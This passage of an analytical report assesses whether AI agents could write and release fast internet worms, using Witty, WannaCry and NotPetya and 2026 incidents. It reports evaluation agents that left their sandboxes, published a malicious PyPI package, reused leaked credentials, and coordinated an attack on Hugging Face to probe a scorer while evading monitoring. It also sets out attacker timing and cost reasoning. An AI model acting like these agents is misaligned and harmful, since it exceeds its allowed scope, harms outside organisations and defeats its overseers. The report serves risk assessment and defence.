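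TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that the hundreds of supposed exploits that appeared after the patches were broken and probably written by AI, and that defenders had to spend time checking them. Language models can quickly produce code that looks like an exploit, so the number of published exploits is a poor guide to how many attackers have a working one.

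The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) also reports real attacks that appear to use the same flaws. In one, at a European government body, the attackers reached password hashes and the secrets used to generate one-time login codes, and there were signs that they had used AI agents. The reported activity was scanning and individual break-ins, with no sign of code copying itself from server to server. Early reports could miss a small or short-lived worm, but one that had spread through a sizeable part of the world's PHP servers would be hard to miss.

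### Failed attempts and cost

An ordinary criminal campaign can succeed even if many of its attacks fail. Vanderlee expects attackers to keep adopting autonomous tools because a wider reach will probably make up for a lower success rate. But in the combined design, the worm won't spread at all if its only exploit doesn't work.

But the agent can find this out before release, as the PaperCut attacker did with the test network. Failed attempts in private do not alert anyone. The Toronto worm, which could read new advisories, succeeded in 13 of 27 attempts on its one recent network flaw. If attempts were independent and each had that chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one working exploit about 96 per cent of the time. The five would take about as long as one if run in parallel.

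Attempts on the same flaw are not really independent. If a flaw is too hard for a model, five copies of the model will probably all fail. Repetition therefore helps much less with hard flaws than with careless errors in the code, which caused most of the Toronto failures.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Underground sellers of stolen access to language models charge between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens (word fragments), according to TechRadar. If preparing an exploit took, for illustration, 100 million tokens, it would cost between $10 and $2,500. Some criminals avoid even that by taking over a company's cloud account and running models at its expense, and Mandiant has seen such fraud exceed $100,000 in a day. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that AI makes it cheaper for small criminal groups to do work that might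 once have required a specialist.

### From a working exploit to a worm

An exploit that works once, against a server someone chose, is only part of a worm. The flaw has to be exploitable over a network, without an account on the machine and without a user opening a file or clicking a link. The worm also needs enough vulnerable machines within reach of one another, and the exploit has to work on machines its author has never seen, with nobody correcting it.

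The PaperCut flaws met several of these conditions. Used together, they let an outsider run commands on the server without a password, and the software runs with very high privileges by default. The campaign still relied on the attacker's agents rather than on infected servers attacking other servers. Vanderlee describes agents that try several routes into a system and troubleshoot errors as they go, which a scripted worm cannot do.

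Results also varied between victims. The attackers collected credentials from 280 of them but gained control of the whole company network at only 12, which took from five minutes to 144. Some of the variation comes from the attacker leaving victims alone for days. A worm doesn't need control of a whole network, because it only has to run on the server and attack the next one. But testing on a single server cannot show how a script will behave on hundreds of differently configured ones.

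Unreliability limits a worm's reach more than its speed. Suppose a worm like Slammer worked on only 60 per cent of the machines with the flaw. Both K and the pool of machines it could infect would fall to 60 per cent, and by the epidemic equation the worm would infect 90 per cent of the smaller pool in about four and a half minutes instead of just under three. The other 40 per cent would escape, but defenders would gain less than two minutes. An attacker who cared mainly about speed might therefore release an unreliable worm.

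The small number of vulnerable servers is a much bigger obstacle. An attack that chains two flaws in a print server has to exchange several messages with its target, as Code Red did. If a worm attacked as quickly as Code Red and chose addresses at random, the equation gives a doubling time of 13 days for a pool of 440 servers, the number that the PaperCut attacker is known to have compromised. The worm would take about five months to reach 90 per cent of them. The real pool was certainly larger, but even with ten times as many servers, reaching 90 per cent would take about 20 days. At its fastest recorded rate of 11 organisations in 26 seconds, the actual campaign could have broken into all 395 organisations in about 16 minutes. An attacker would therefore gain little by using a worm against a product like PaperCut. Worms are most useful where the vulnerable machines are too numerous to attack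 individually, or where an attacker cannot reach them directly.

No published measurement covers the extra work of turning an exploit into a worm. In the PaperCut case, the exploit took hours. Making the code copy itself and testing it on varied machines could plausibly take an agent another day or several, though this is a guess. People made the Witty worm within about a day of the flaw's disclosure, so a total of one day is possible for a suitable flaw and a skilled author. Suzu Labs reports that in May 2026 US officials were considering whether to shorten a default patching deadline from two weeks to three days. An attacker who needed one or two days would finish before even the shorter deadline.

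An attacker with an undisclosed flaw has no such deadline. The agent could spend weeks testing, and the pool of vulnerable machines would stay the same size unless somebody else found the flaw. In an earlier report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal with a zero-day exploit that Google believes was developed with AI. The criminal planned to use it in a mass attack, which Google may have prevented by discovering the flaw first.

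### How rare suitable flaws are

Published counts support only a rough estimate. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed flaws of high or critical severity that attackers were confirmed to have used in 2025, up from 71 the year before. High or critical severity means a score of at least seven out of ten on the industry's standard scale. The scale considers whether an attack works over a network and whether it needs an account or a user's help, but not how many machines run the software.

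Many of the 146 flaws would be useless to a worm. Two of the three recent flaws on the Toronto network were, though three flaws chosen for an experiment are not a fair sample. Attackers prefer flaws they can use from outside, and those that ransomware groups exploited tended to be in file-transfer systems, collaboration platforms and devices at the edge of networks. So if between a third and two thirds of the 146 allowed entry over a network without an account or a user's help, and one in five of those was in software running on tens of thousands of machines that could reach one another, that leaves roughly ten to twenty flaws a year.

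The one-in-five share is a guess, and the answer changes in proportion to it. The starting number may also be too low, because it leaves out flaws that no attacker bothered to use. If agents make exploits easier to write, attackers will use more of these flaws, and some could suit a worm. Even ten suitable flaws a year would far outnumber the large, fast worms people have released, so a shortage of flaws is probably not the main reason such worms have been rare.

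## Checking the record of human planners who released fast worms

People have already prepared worms over days or months without AI, chosen when to release them, and left a fixed script to spread by itself. Investigators of Witty (2004) and NotPetya (2017) reconstructed some of the planning as well as the spread. WannaCry, which appeared a few weeks before NotPetya, shows most clearly what happens when a released worm contains a mistake.

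### Witty

Witty attacked firewall and intrusion-detection products from Internet Security Systems (ISS). *Analyzing the Attacker* (Weaver and Ellis, 2004) reports that the security firm eEye found the flaw on 8 March 2004 and that ISS released corrected versions the next day. eEye published a description of the flaw on 18 March, and the worm appeared on the evening of 19 March, US Pacific time. *The Spread of the Witty Worm* (Shannon and Moore, 2004) described this as the shortest known interval between the disclosure of a flaw and the release of a worm that exploited it.

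Witty's time-to-exploit is therefore one day counted from disclosure, or ten counted from the patch. The extra nine days did little for most customers, because the release notes for one of the products did not mention a security fix and so gave no sign that the update was urgent.

Shannon and Moore recorded the outbreak with a network telescope, a large block of unused internet addresses where nearly all incoming traffic is abnormal. The number of active copies levelled off after about 45 minutes, and they estimate that Witty infected at most 12,000 machines. Mikko (2004), in *Witty once more*, a post on the security company F-Secure's blog, thought this estimate was low. Many machines damaged themselves before they had sent much traffic, and others sat behind firewalls that may have hidden them from the telescope. Even if he was right, the pool was probably much smaller than Slammer's. Witty's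 victims were also people who had taken the trouble to install security software.

The epidemic equation describes the outbreak fairly well. The telescope had seen 160 infected machines after 30 seconds. *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event* (Kumar, Paxson and Weaver, 2005) reports that after 1,000 seconds Witty had infected roughly a third of the machines it would reach in its first 75 minutes. That means infections doubled about every three minutes, and at that rate the worm would have reached 90 per cent of its pool in half an hour. It took somewhat longer, probably because, like Slammer, it overloaded the links it was using.

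### Whether Witty had a seed population

The telescope recorded 110 infected machines in the first ten seconds. Shannon and Moore calculated that a single copy attacking random addresses had less than one chance in 10^607 of infecting so many so quickly. They concluded that the attacker either had a hit list of vulnerable machines to attack first or already controlled a group of machines.

In 2004 Weaver and Ellis thought the worm had probably started on machines that the attacker already controlled. Weaver changed his mind after working with Kumar and Paxson. They used each machine's traffic to work out which random numbers its copy of the worm was generating, which let them compare what the copy did with what the code should have done. The early machines behaved like ordinary victims and even damaged their own disks, so the attacker had not been running special software on them.

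One machine, with an address at a European internet provider, behaved differently and was running a separate program. Kumar and colleagues call it Patient Zero and argue that the attacker used it to work through a hit list. They also traced 135 infected machines to a single US military site, 110 of which had appeared within ten seconds of the start. Weaver, commenting on Schneier's blog post about the research, *Analysis of the Witty Worm* (2005), repeated their conclusion that the attacker had launched the worm from one host and knew a set of victims in advance.

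Errata Security (2014) disputes this. Some of the ISS products monitored all the traffic on a network link, so a message carrying the worm to any machine on that link could infect them. A sensor watching millions of addresses would be infected almost at once, without a hit list. Each copy of the worm also sent out leftover data that preserved traces of the copies before it. A hit list of a hundred machines should have produced about a hundred lines of descent, but Errata Security found only two in this data. In its account, the attacker's program happened to hit two military sensors, which infected the others within a second.

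Kumar and colleagues considered the monitoring explanation and rejected it because many of the machines began attacking others before any infectious message had reached even their own block of 65,536 addresses. This is a strong objection if the sensors were watching that block. Errata Security suggests that the Army gave its sensors addresses from one block but used them to watch other networks, in which case the check covered the wrong addresses. The evidence that the Army did this is thin, consisting mainly of the site's monitoring role and a tweet from a former Army security engineer.

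Both primary papers report that Witty had a prepared start from many machines, which contradicts the statement that it had no seed population. I would not treat the number 110 as settled, though, because the 2014 argument rests on details of the first half-second that the 2005 check may not have covered. The two sides agree that somebody wrote a separate program to launch the worm from Patient Zero, which is evidence of preparation whether or not the program used a hit list.

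The dispute matters less for the speed of the outbreak. Starting from 110 machines instead of one skips 6.8 doublings, or about twenty minutes for Witty. Weaver and Ellis called the seeding "almost superfluous" because they expected an unseeded Witty to spread worldwide in under two hours.

### What Witty's author could not change

Between bursts of attacks, each copy of Witty overwrote a randomly chosen part of the machine's disk, repeating this until the machine crashed. Half the infected machines were inactive after twelve hours. Shannon and Moore attribute this mainly to the damage, although filtering and repairs contributed. Most of the crashes came after the worm had run out of new victims, so the payload did little to limit the worm's spread. But it destroyed the machines the author had just captured, and the worm had no channel for updating those that survived.

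Weaver and Ellis used the payload to infer a possible motive. They reasoned that an opportunist would have preferred to keep control of the machines, so the worm's author may have wanted to hurt ISS or some of its customers.

They also reported that the worm had no significant bugs, which they took as a sign of testing. But the 2005 reconstruction found a subtle error in how Witty chose addresses, which meant it never attacked about 10 per cent of the internet. The worm's author had apparently followed a textbook's advice on random numbers in a situation where it did not apply. Roughly a tenth of the vulnerable machines escaped, apart from a few that were infected indirectly.

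How long the author spent on Witty is unknown. Weaver and Ellis think a skilled person could have written and tested it in the two days after disclosure. The author might also have seen the disclosure early and had more than a week, or have written most of the worm in advance and waited for a suitable flaw. Kumar and colleagues speculate that the author was an ISS insider. Gary Longsine, a reader of Schneier's post, objected that someone with a prototype ready might have needed only a few hours and no inside knowledge.

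### WannaCry

WannaCry's creators had help with the hardest part, the exploit. Microsoft patched the flaw, which was in Windows file sharing, in mid-March 2017. On 14 April a group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a working exploit that it claimed came from the US National Security Agency. The worm appeared on 12 May, according to the timeline in Deutsche Telekom's *Petya or NotPetya*, 59 days after the patch and 28 days after the leak. Enough machines were still unpatched for WannaCry to infect hundreds of thousands.

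Each copy of WannaCry first tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed the address while studying the worm and registered it about seven hours after the outbreak began, without knowing that this would stop it. New copies that could reach the address then quit before encrypting files or spreading. This did not help machines that were already encrypted, and copies on networks that blocked the address carried on.

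It is unclear why the authors included the check. Every copy of the worm carried it, and they had no way to remove it after release. Within days, new versions appeared that checked different addresses, and researchers registered those too. The mistake cut the authors' first wave short. They also collected only about $140,000 in ransom, less than a dollar per infected machine.

Hutchins had time to act because WannaCry was slow compared with Slammer and Witty. A researcher who discovered the same kind of flaw in Witty seven hours after its release would have had almost no vulnerable machines left to save.

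### NotPetya

NotPetya began with an attack on a supplier. M.E.Doc was an accounting program used by 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses, according to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*. ESET's *Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor* (2017) found hidden code in three of the program's updates, released on 14 April, 15 May and 22 June 2017. The code let the attackers identify the organisation each machine belonged to and send commands to the machine. They therefore had access to some customers' machines 74 days before they released the worm on 27 June.

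ESET links the same group to three earlier ransomware programs. The third, XData, went out through M.E.Doc on 18 May and infected few machines. ESET hypothesizes that the M.E.Doc update of 17 May, which did not contain the hidden code, surprised the attackers, and that most customers had installed it by the time they acted, so the attackers could no longer reach those customers through the hidden code.

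The attackers waited longer after the June update, and this time no clean version came out before they released the worm. On 27 June, the day before a Ukrainian public holiday, they used a stolen administrator's login to redirect M.E.Doc's update server. Cisco Talos saw new organisations become infected only between 9:12 and 12:31 UTC. The attackers restored the server's settings two minutes later, and that evening they wiped the other machine they had been using.

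Once inside an organisation, NotPetya spread without further help. It used EternalBlue, a second leaked exploit, EternalRomance, and login details taken from infected machines, so patching alone did not protect a network. The shipping company Maersk had installed the June update on one server in its Ukrainian office. An administrator logged in to that server on 26 June, and the worm used the administrator's credentials the next day. It spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes and brought down the company's systems worldwide within about an hour, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

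Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers. If the worm infected all of them in those seven minutes, starting from one server, the equation gives a doubling time of about 22 seconds. The comparison is rough because the equation assumes random attacks, while a worm with an administrator's credentials can go straight from one machine to the next.

Maersk needed 13 days to restore its global applications after NotPetya and put its total loss at $350 million. The worm reached at least 65 countries, though about three quarters of the reported infections were in Ukraine. In 2020 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* announced charges against six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks, and accused four of them of developing parts of NotPetya. No court has tested the charges. The victims named in the indictment include a Pennsylvania hospital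 group that lost its main clinical systems for about a week.

It is less clear how much of this the planners intended. Cisco Talos thinks the targets were Ukraine and organisations that chose to do business there, which would include Maersk. A hospital group in Pennsylvania is a much less obvious target. Whatever they intended, the planners chose only where the worm entered, and the connections between networks determined who else it harmed.

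Before the release, the attackers did have an update channel through hidden code in M.E.Doc, which checked for new commands every two minutes. ESET and Cisco Talos report that the attackers used this channel to launch the worm, and neither describes any commands to the worm afterwards. The attack also exposed the channel. Cisco Talos concluded that the attackers had "burned a significant capability" and, with moderate confidence, that they must have had a replacement or known how to get one. According to the US charges, the same unit used different malware to disrupt the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in February 2018.

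### The three outbreaks compared

| | Witty | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Between a few hours and eleven days, unless the author found the flaw independently; included a separate launch program | At most four weeks with the leaked exploit, unless the authors had it earlier | At least 74 days of access through M.E.Doc, after a failed release in May |
| Delay | One day after disclosure, ten after the patch | 59 days after the patch | About 15 weeks after the patch |
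| Time to peak | About 45 minutes | Several hours at least; the kill switch interfered after about seven | Seven minutes inside Maersk; just over three hours for new organisations |
| Ability to adapt | None after release | None in released copies; new versions within days | None in the worm; the planners changed their approach between releases |
| End | The payload crashed its hosts, half within twelve hours | The kill switch stopped most new infections | The worm disabled its hosts and the attackers closed the entry point |

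NotPetya was the most prepared operation and caused the most damage, but its planners spent much of their time obtaining access and waiting for an opportunity rather than writing the worm. Witty's author may have spent very little time preparing, yet the worm reached nearly every vulnerable machine within an hour.

### Replacing the person with an agent

Witty suggests that an agent could gain time by checking patches continuously. Weaver and Ellis thought it unlikely that the worm's author had found the flaw by studying the patch, because nothing public indicated that the patch fixed a vulnerability. The patch-comparing tool that Google found in 2026 examines new patches continuously, with or without such an indication. If an agent had noticed the ISS fix on 9 March and prepared a worm in two days, its operator could have released it on 11 March, a week before the disclosure, when most customers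 would not have known that they needed to update.

Continuous work would have saved less time in the NotPetya operation. If four people worked full-time for all 74 days, at 40 hours a week, they put in about 1,700 hours. One agent working around the clock at the same pace would need about 71 days, and ten agents would need about a week if they could divide the work.

The whole operation depended on M.E.Doc's release schedule, which even ten agents could not have sped up. But an agent watching at all hours might have noticed that the 17 May update was clean and held back XData.

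Agents would probably make a bigger difference to the number of attempts. Weaver and Ellis considered Witty's author the first to combine skill with substantial malice, and that combination is rare. If an agent supplies the skill, the person behind it needs only malice and some money. Suppose, for illustration, that fifteen flaws a year suit a worm. If someone turned one in fifty of them into a worm within days of disclosure, such a worm would appear about every three years. At one in ten, three would appear every two years.

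Each attempt would also cost less, although no published figure covers a complete worm. The earlier estimate of $10 to $2,500 for preparing an exploit is small compared with one specialist's monthly wages. A failed release would then matter less to the attacker, who could try again with the next suitable flaw. NotPetya's planners could afford several failures because, if the US charges are right, a state was paying them.

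An agent could also test more thoroughly, and another review of the code might have caught WannaCry's kill switch. Witty's error would have been harder to catch because its author had misapplied sound advice. A language model trained on the same textbooks could make the same mistake and miss it on review. Kumar and colleagues note that virtually all large worms have had significant bugs. Whether a person or an agent writes the script, a bug that survives testing is in every copy, and the planner can correct it only by releasing another worm.

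An AI agent would not have shortened the seven minutes the worm took at Maersk by much, and it would not have let the planners control where the worm spread after it left the networks they chose.

AI agents don't give people a reason to release fast worms either. Witty destroyed the machines it captured, and WannaCry earned little money relative to the attention it attracted. A criminal who wants money can attack organisations directly, as the PaperCut attacker did. Worms that are easy to make would appeal mostly to people who want disruption for its own sake, or to states that can accept damage beyond the target.

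## Checking what agents have released so far

As of early December 2026, no AI agent is confirmed to have written and released a worm. The closest events are two accidents during safety tests, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, and a few criminal campaigns that relied on agents. Agents broke into real systems in both accidents and in at least one of the campaigns, but no published account describes the agents' code copying itself from machine to machine.

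Four questions help to judge how close an event comes to the combined design. Did an agent write the code? Did the agent decide to release it, with no person choosing the moment or approving the release? Did the code then spread by itself? Did the agent act again afterwards, for example by using what the code had collected? Witty, WannaCry and NotPetya all spread by themselves, but people wrote and released them.

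### The Mythos 5 package

Anthropic tests its models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 was told it was in a simulation without internet access. It did have internet access, because of a configuration mistake that neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the exercise had noticed. The safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were off, as is usual in these tests.

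Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that worked out that a fictional company's machines would install a certain Python package. The model wrote a malicious package and published it on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One of them, at a security company, leaked login credentials to the model, which used them to get further into the company's systems.

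Anthropic added in a later assessment that the model published three versions of the package, used the leaked credentials on a live database, and was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

The agent therefore wrote the code, released it and acted again afterwards, but the code did not spread by itself. Each of the 15 systems got the package from PyPI, and Anthropic describes no code that passed it on to others. K in the epidemic equation was zero, so removing the package from PyPI ended the spread. Removing a worm from one source would not stop it, because every infected machine is a new source.

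The count of 15 systems is also a poor guide to how far such a package could reach. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolated environments to check them. Few other people had reason to install this one, since the only instructions that mentioned it came from a company that did not exist. A package that people already used could have reached many more machines in an hour.

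The session record also gives a rough idea of preparation time. The model took 1,881 actions. It had decided to publish a package by about action 70 and published one at around action 1,400, so roughly 70 per cent of the session fell between the decision and the release. It spent most of that time trying to get a PyPI account and, like NotPetya's planners, spent more time on access than on code. Anthropic says the runs in its incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so if the actions were evenly spaced, the delay was between about seven hours and a day.

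### Whether the model decided to release it

Anthropic's two accounts differ on how far the release was the model's own decision. In July the company called its incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. Mythos 5 had written early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable, but after further reasoning it again concluded that the internet it could see was fake.

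The later assessment withdraws much of that defence. Anthropic's researchers showed the outputs that the model had seen during the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The researchers also replayed parts of the session with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model then admitted more often that it might be doing harm, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

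These experiments are limited because the researchers replayed short stretches of a long session and used AI models to classify most of the results. They also built a simulated version of the exercise, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models always stated first that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case.

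It seems fair to count the release as the agent's own decision, since nobody asked it to publish anything and it chose how and when to do so. But people had told it to attack something, and it pursued no goal beyond that exercise. A victim suffers the same damage whatever the model believed about where it was. That belief matters more for estimating how often this might happen again, because a criminal would not need a model to be confused.

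Anthropic learned of the incident only by rereading old test records. It began the review on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI had disclosed its own accident, and had found three incidents by the next day. It started notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. None of them had detected the activity, including the security company whose credentials the model had used.

### The attack on Hugging Face

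In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The tests ran without the usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or each other, but they managed to reach both. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, though GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells to the public, also took part. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets.

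METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, sent three people to OpenAI's offices to study what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

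According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one underlying machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. According to an extract that skybrian reproduces in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, dating from 9 to 13 July, and estimated that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its systems.

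OpenAI had earlier warnings that its agents were misbehaving, but it did not connect them to Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags the agents' activity; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | A second alert leads OpenAI to find that agents control an internal service, which it takes offline |
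| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests |
| 11 July | Agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the attackers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion by an AI agent system |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI, apparently unrelated, starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
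| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week and used its own AI for much of the analysis. Hugging Face therefore noticed within about two days and correctly identified the type of attacker, while the company running the agents took nine days from the first command to notice.

### Why the agents attacked

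Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to cheat by stealing the solutions to their test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). METR's investigators, who could read the agents' reasoning, found instead that the attack seemed mainly intended to learn how an automated scorer worked (Wijk and colleagues). Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a general way to produce the answers, but they held back because they expected the scorer to read their records and reject any answer obtained improperly.

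OpenAI had not actually switched on any such check, so hundreds of agents attacked a company for information that they did not need.

The investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 extremely long records, so they relied heavily on AI to read them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published, though they say nothing important to their conclusions was removed without disclosure. They are still better placed to judge the agents' motives than Hugging Face, which could see only the agents' actions.

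Most of the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected the results to help the others on the board. This motive helps explain why activity fell away, since an attacker who wanted money or disruption would have had reason to keep going. By the morning of 12 July, the attack had produced little of use against the scorer, and many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that the investigators identified.

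### How the Hugging Face attack differs from a worm

The agents wrote the attack code, decided to use it and kept working for as long as they had access. They also had an update channel. One agent wrote a small control program that checked for new commands every five seconds, and agents installed it on Hugging Face's servers. NotPetya's planners had a similar channel in M.E.Doc.

The control program did not copy itself. Agents attacked each server to install it, so the number of compromised machines depended on what the agents did next. At Slammer's initial growth rate, the program would have passed 41 machines in under a minute. The comparison is a little unfair because the agents were trying to get deeper into one company, not to infect as many machines as possible.

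From 9 July, agents also attacked OpenAI's own network by replacing a trusted piece of software in an internal store with a malicious version. Other machines requesting the software could have received this copy, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran it. Like the PyPI package, this code could not spread by itself and would have reached new machines through an ordinary delivery service.

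Agents that had no part in the original attack can also follow up on it. On 19 July, agents using a different research model in a separate test found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents had not prevented this, because the key material still worked.

### Other accidents and simulated tests

Anthropic's review found two other incidents along with the Mythos 5 package. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In the other, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded the company was real. Anthropic later added an incident from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems. These were direct break-ins by single agents, which left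 no code behind that could spread further.

The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case of similar or greater severity. A smaller search in July had missed the January incident, so even a developer with complete records can overlook an incident.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported an accident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

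Anthropic also tested its models in simulations based on these accidents, including one that used parts of the Hugging Face attack. Mythos 5 was the most willing to act against outsiders or leave its test environment, and Anthropic says it seems to be an outlier on tests of recklessness and biased reasoning. But the two newer models also took harmful actions in some runs, which suggests that the behavior behind the Mythos 5 package isn't limited to that model.

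### Deliberate use by criminals

The accidents involved strong models with their safeguards off, and Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did. Criminals have to get around such safeguards or use a model without them. They also choose their own goals, so their attacks are not limited to the length of a test.

The best-documented criminal case is the PaperCut campaign, in which agents worked within limits that a person had set. The patch-comparing tool that Google found, exploit_agent, needed less supervision, but Google did not report that it produced a worm. TechRadar reports that Google has also confirmed that attackers used two openly available agent frameworks against live targets. One attacker used a customised version of such a framework to probe many organisations in Asia from August to early October 2026. Google's analysts say that these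 frameworks currently trade stealth for speed.

The agent that Symantec's researchers captured in the summer of 2026 was meant to operate with the least human involvement. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. Infosecurity Magazine reports that these included finding targets, breaking in, installing cryptocurrency miners and reinfecting machines it had lost. The agent ran on other people's AI models, which it reached through exposed services or stolen keys. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that Symantec's researchers thought it was designed to sustain itself, with each compromise paying for the next.

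Much less is known about what the agent achieved. The researchers captured its instructions with a honeypot, a decoy that imitates an unprotected AI service. The decoy did not run the attacker's tools. According to TechRadar, Symantec does not say how many victims the agent compromised. The instructions came with about 74 tools, so people or another AI system may have written most of the code in advance. Even if the agent worked as intended, it would be closer to a reasoning worm than to the combined design, because a model would still direct each attack.

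### The events against the four tests

| Event | Did an agent write the code? | Did it release the code on its own decision? | Did the code spread by itself? | Did the agent act again afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 package (accident) | Yes | Yes, during an exercise that people had set | No | Yes, with leaked credentials |
| Attack on Hugging Face (accident) | Yes | Yes, against the limits of the test | No | Yes, until Hugging Face cut it off |
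| PaperCut campaign (criminal) | Probably most of it | Partly; a person set the goals and limits | No | Yes, though it sometimes waited for a person |
| Agent captured by Symantec (criminal) | Unclear; it came with its tools | Yes, by design | Not shown | Yes, by design |
| Witty, 2004 (for comparison) | No | No | Yes | No |

The two accidents come closest to such a worm, and both lack only self-spreading code. Its absence doesn't show that agents can't write it, because the agents had little use for a program that would infect thousands of strangers' computers. Mythos 5 was trying to reach one fictional company, and OpenAI's agents were looking for information about one scorer. The PaperCut attacker had little use for such a program either, and no published case from 2026 shows agents working for someone who mainly wanted disruption.

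*Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic published a simplified experiment in October 2026 in which a model called GLM-5.2 completed a whole cycle of spreading between test machines. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) describes the Toronto prototype. In both cases a model worked on the attack as it spread, so neither tested whether an agent can write a script that spreads dependably without a model's help.

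### Searching for a confirmed case

Two searches of news collections on 4 December 2026 found no confirmed case of an agent writing and releasing a self-spreading worm. The most recent result was from 22 November. According to SC Media, a summary of AI-related incidents disclosed in the third quarter of 2026 lists the Mythos 5 package and the Hugging Face attack separately from the self-spreading package worms of May and June, such as Mini Shai-Hulud, and does not attribute those worms to an agent.

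News searches find only disclosed incidents, and disclosure can be slow. OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to Hugging Face, and Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August. An agent-made worm released in November could still be unexplained in early December.

People would probably notice a large, fast worm within hours, but they might not find out who or what wrote it. Nobody has publicly identified the Witty worm's author after more than twenty years, and a finished script may contain no sign that an agent wrote it. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore stronger evidence against an agent having caused a large outbreak than against an agent having helped to write a smaller worm.

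People can also blame AI too readily. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. US Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that a technology contact suspected superintelligent AI, but said he was 98 per cent certain that they were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators traced the aviation problem to a router installation, while JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Microsoft a shortage of network capacity. Neither officials nor the companies reported evidence of malicious AI.

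## Judging whether the attacker can still adapt after release

The most alarming version of the combined design spreads as fast as Slammer and then keeps changing its methods as defenders respond. To do this, the agent must learn what happened, work out a response and deliver it in time to matter. No agent-made worm is available to test this, so the best evidence comes from Shai-Hulud, a family of worms that appeared about ten times between September 2025 and October 2026.

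### An agent's hours against a worm's minutes

If an agent had started work on a new exploit when Slammer or Witty was released and had taken just under four hours, as the agents in the PaperCut campaign did, it would have finished more than three hours after the worm's wave ended.

The epidemic equation can be used to estimate how slowly a worm must spread for an agent to adapt during the outbreak. Starting from one machine, a worm reaches 90 per cent of a pool of 100,000 in about 13.7 / K hours, where K is its initial growth rate per hour. If an agent needs four hours to respond, a worm that doubles faster than about every 12 minutes (K above about 3.4) will have nearly finished spreading by then. Code Red doubled more slowly, so an agent could have changed its approach during that outbreak.

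Some changes need less work than a new exploit. If an agent could find and fix a simple bug in half an hour, the fix would come too late for Slammer but might be ready before Witty finished spreading. Better models will shorten these times. But the agent also has to wait for the information it needs, because in exponential growth most infections happen near the end. Halfway through the 164 seconds that the equation gives for Slammer, the worm would have infected only about 800 of 75,000 machines, too few to show which kinds of machine it would miss.

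An attacker could slow the worm down on purpose to leave time for corrections, but defenders would get the same extra time.

### Three ways to release a worm

An attacker can release a worm and have no further contact with it, keep an update channel to the infected machines, or treat each worm as finished and release a different one later.

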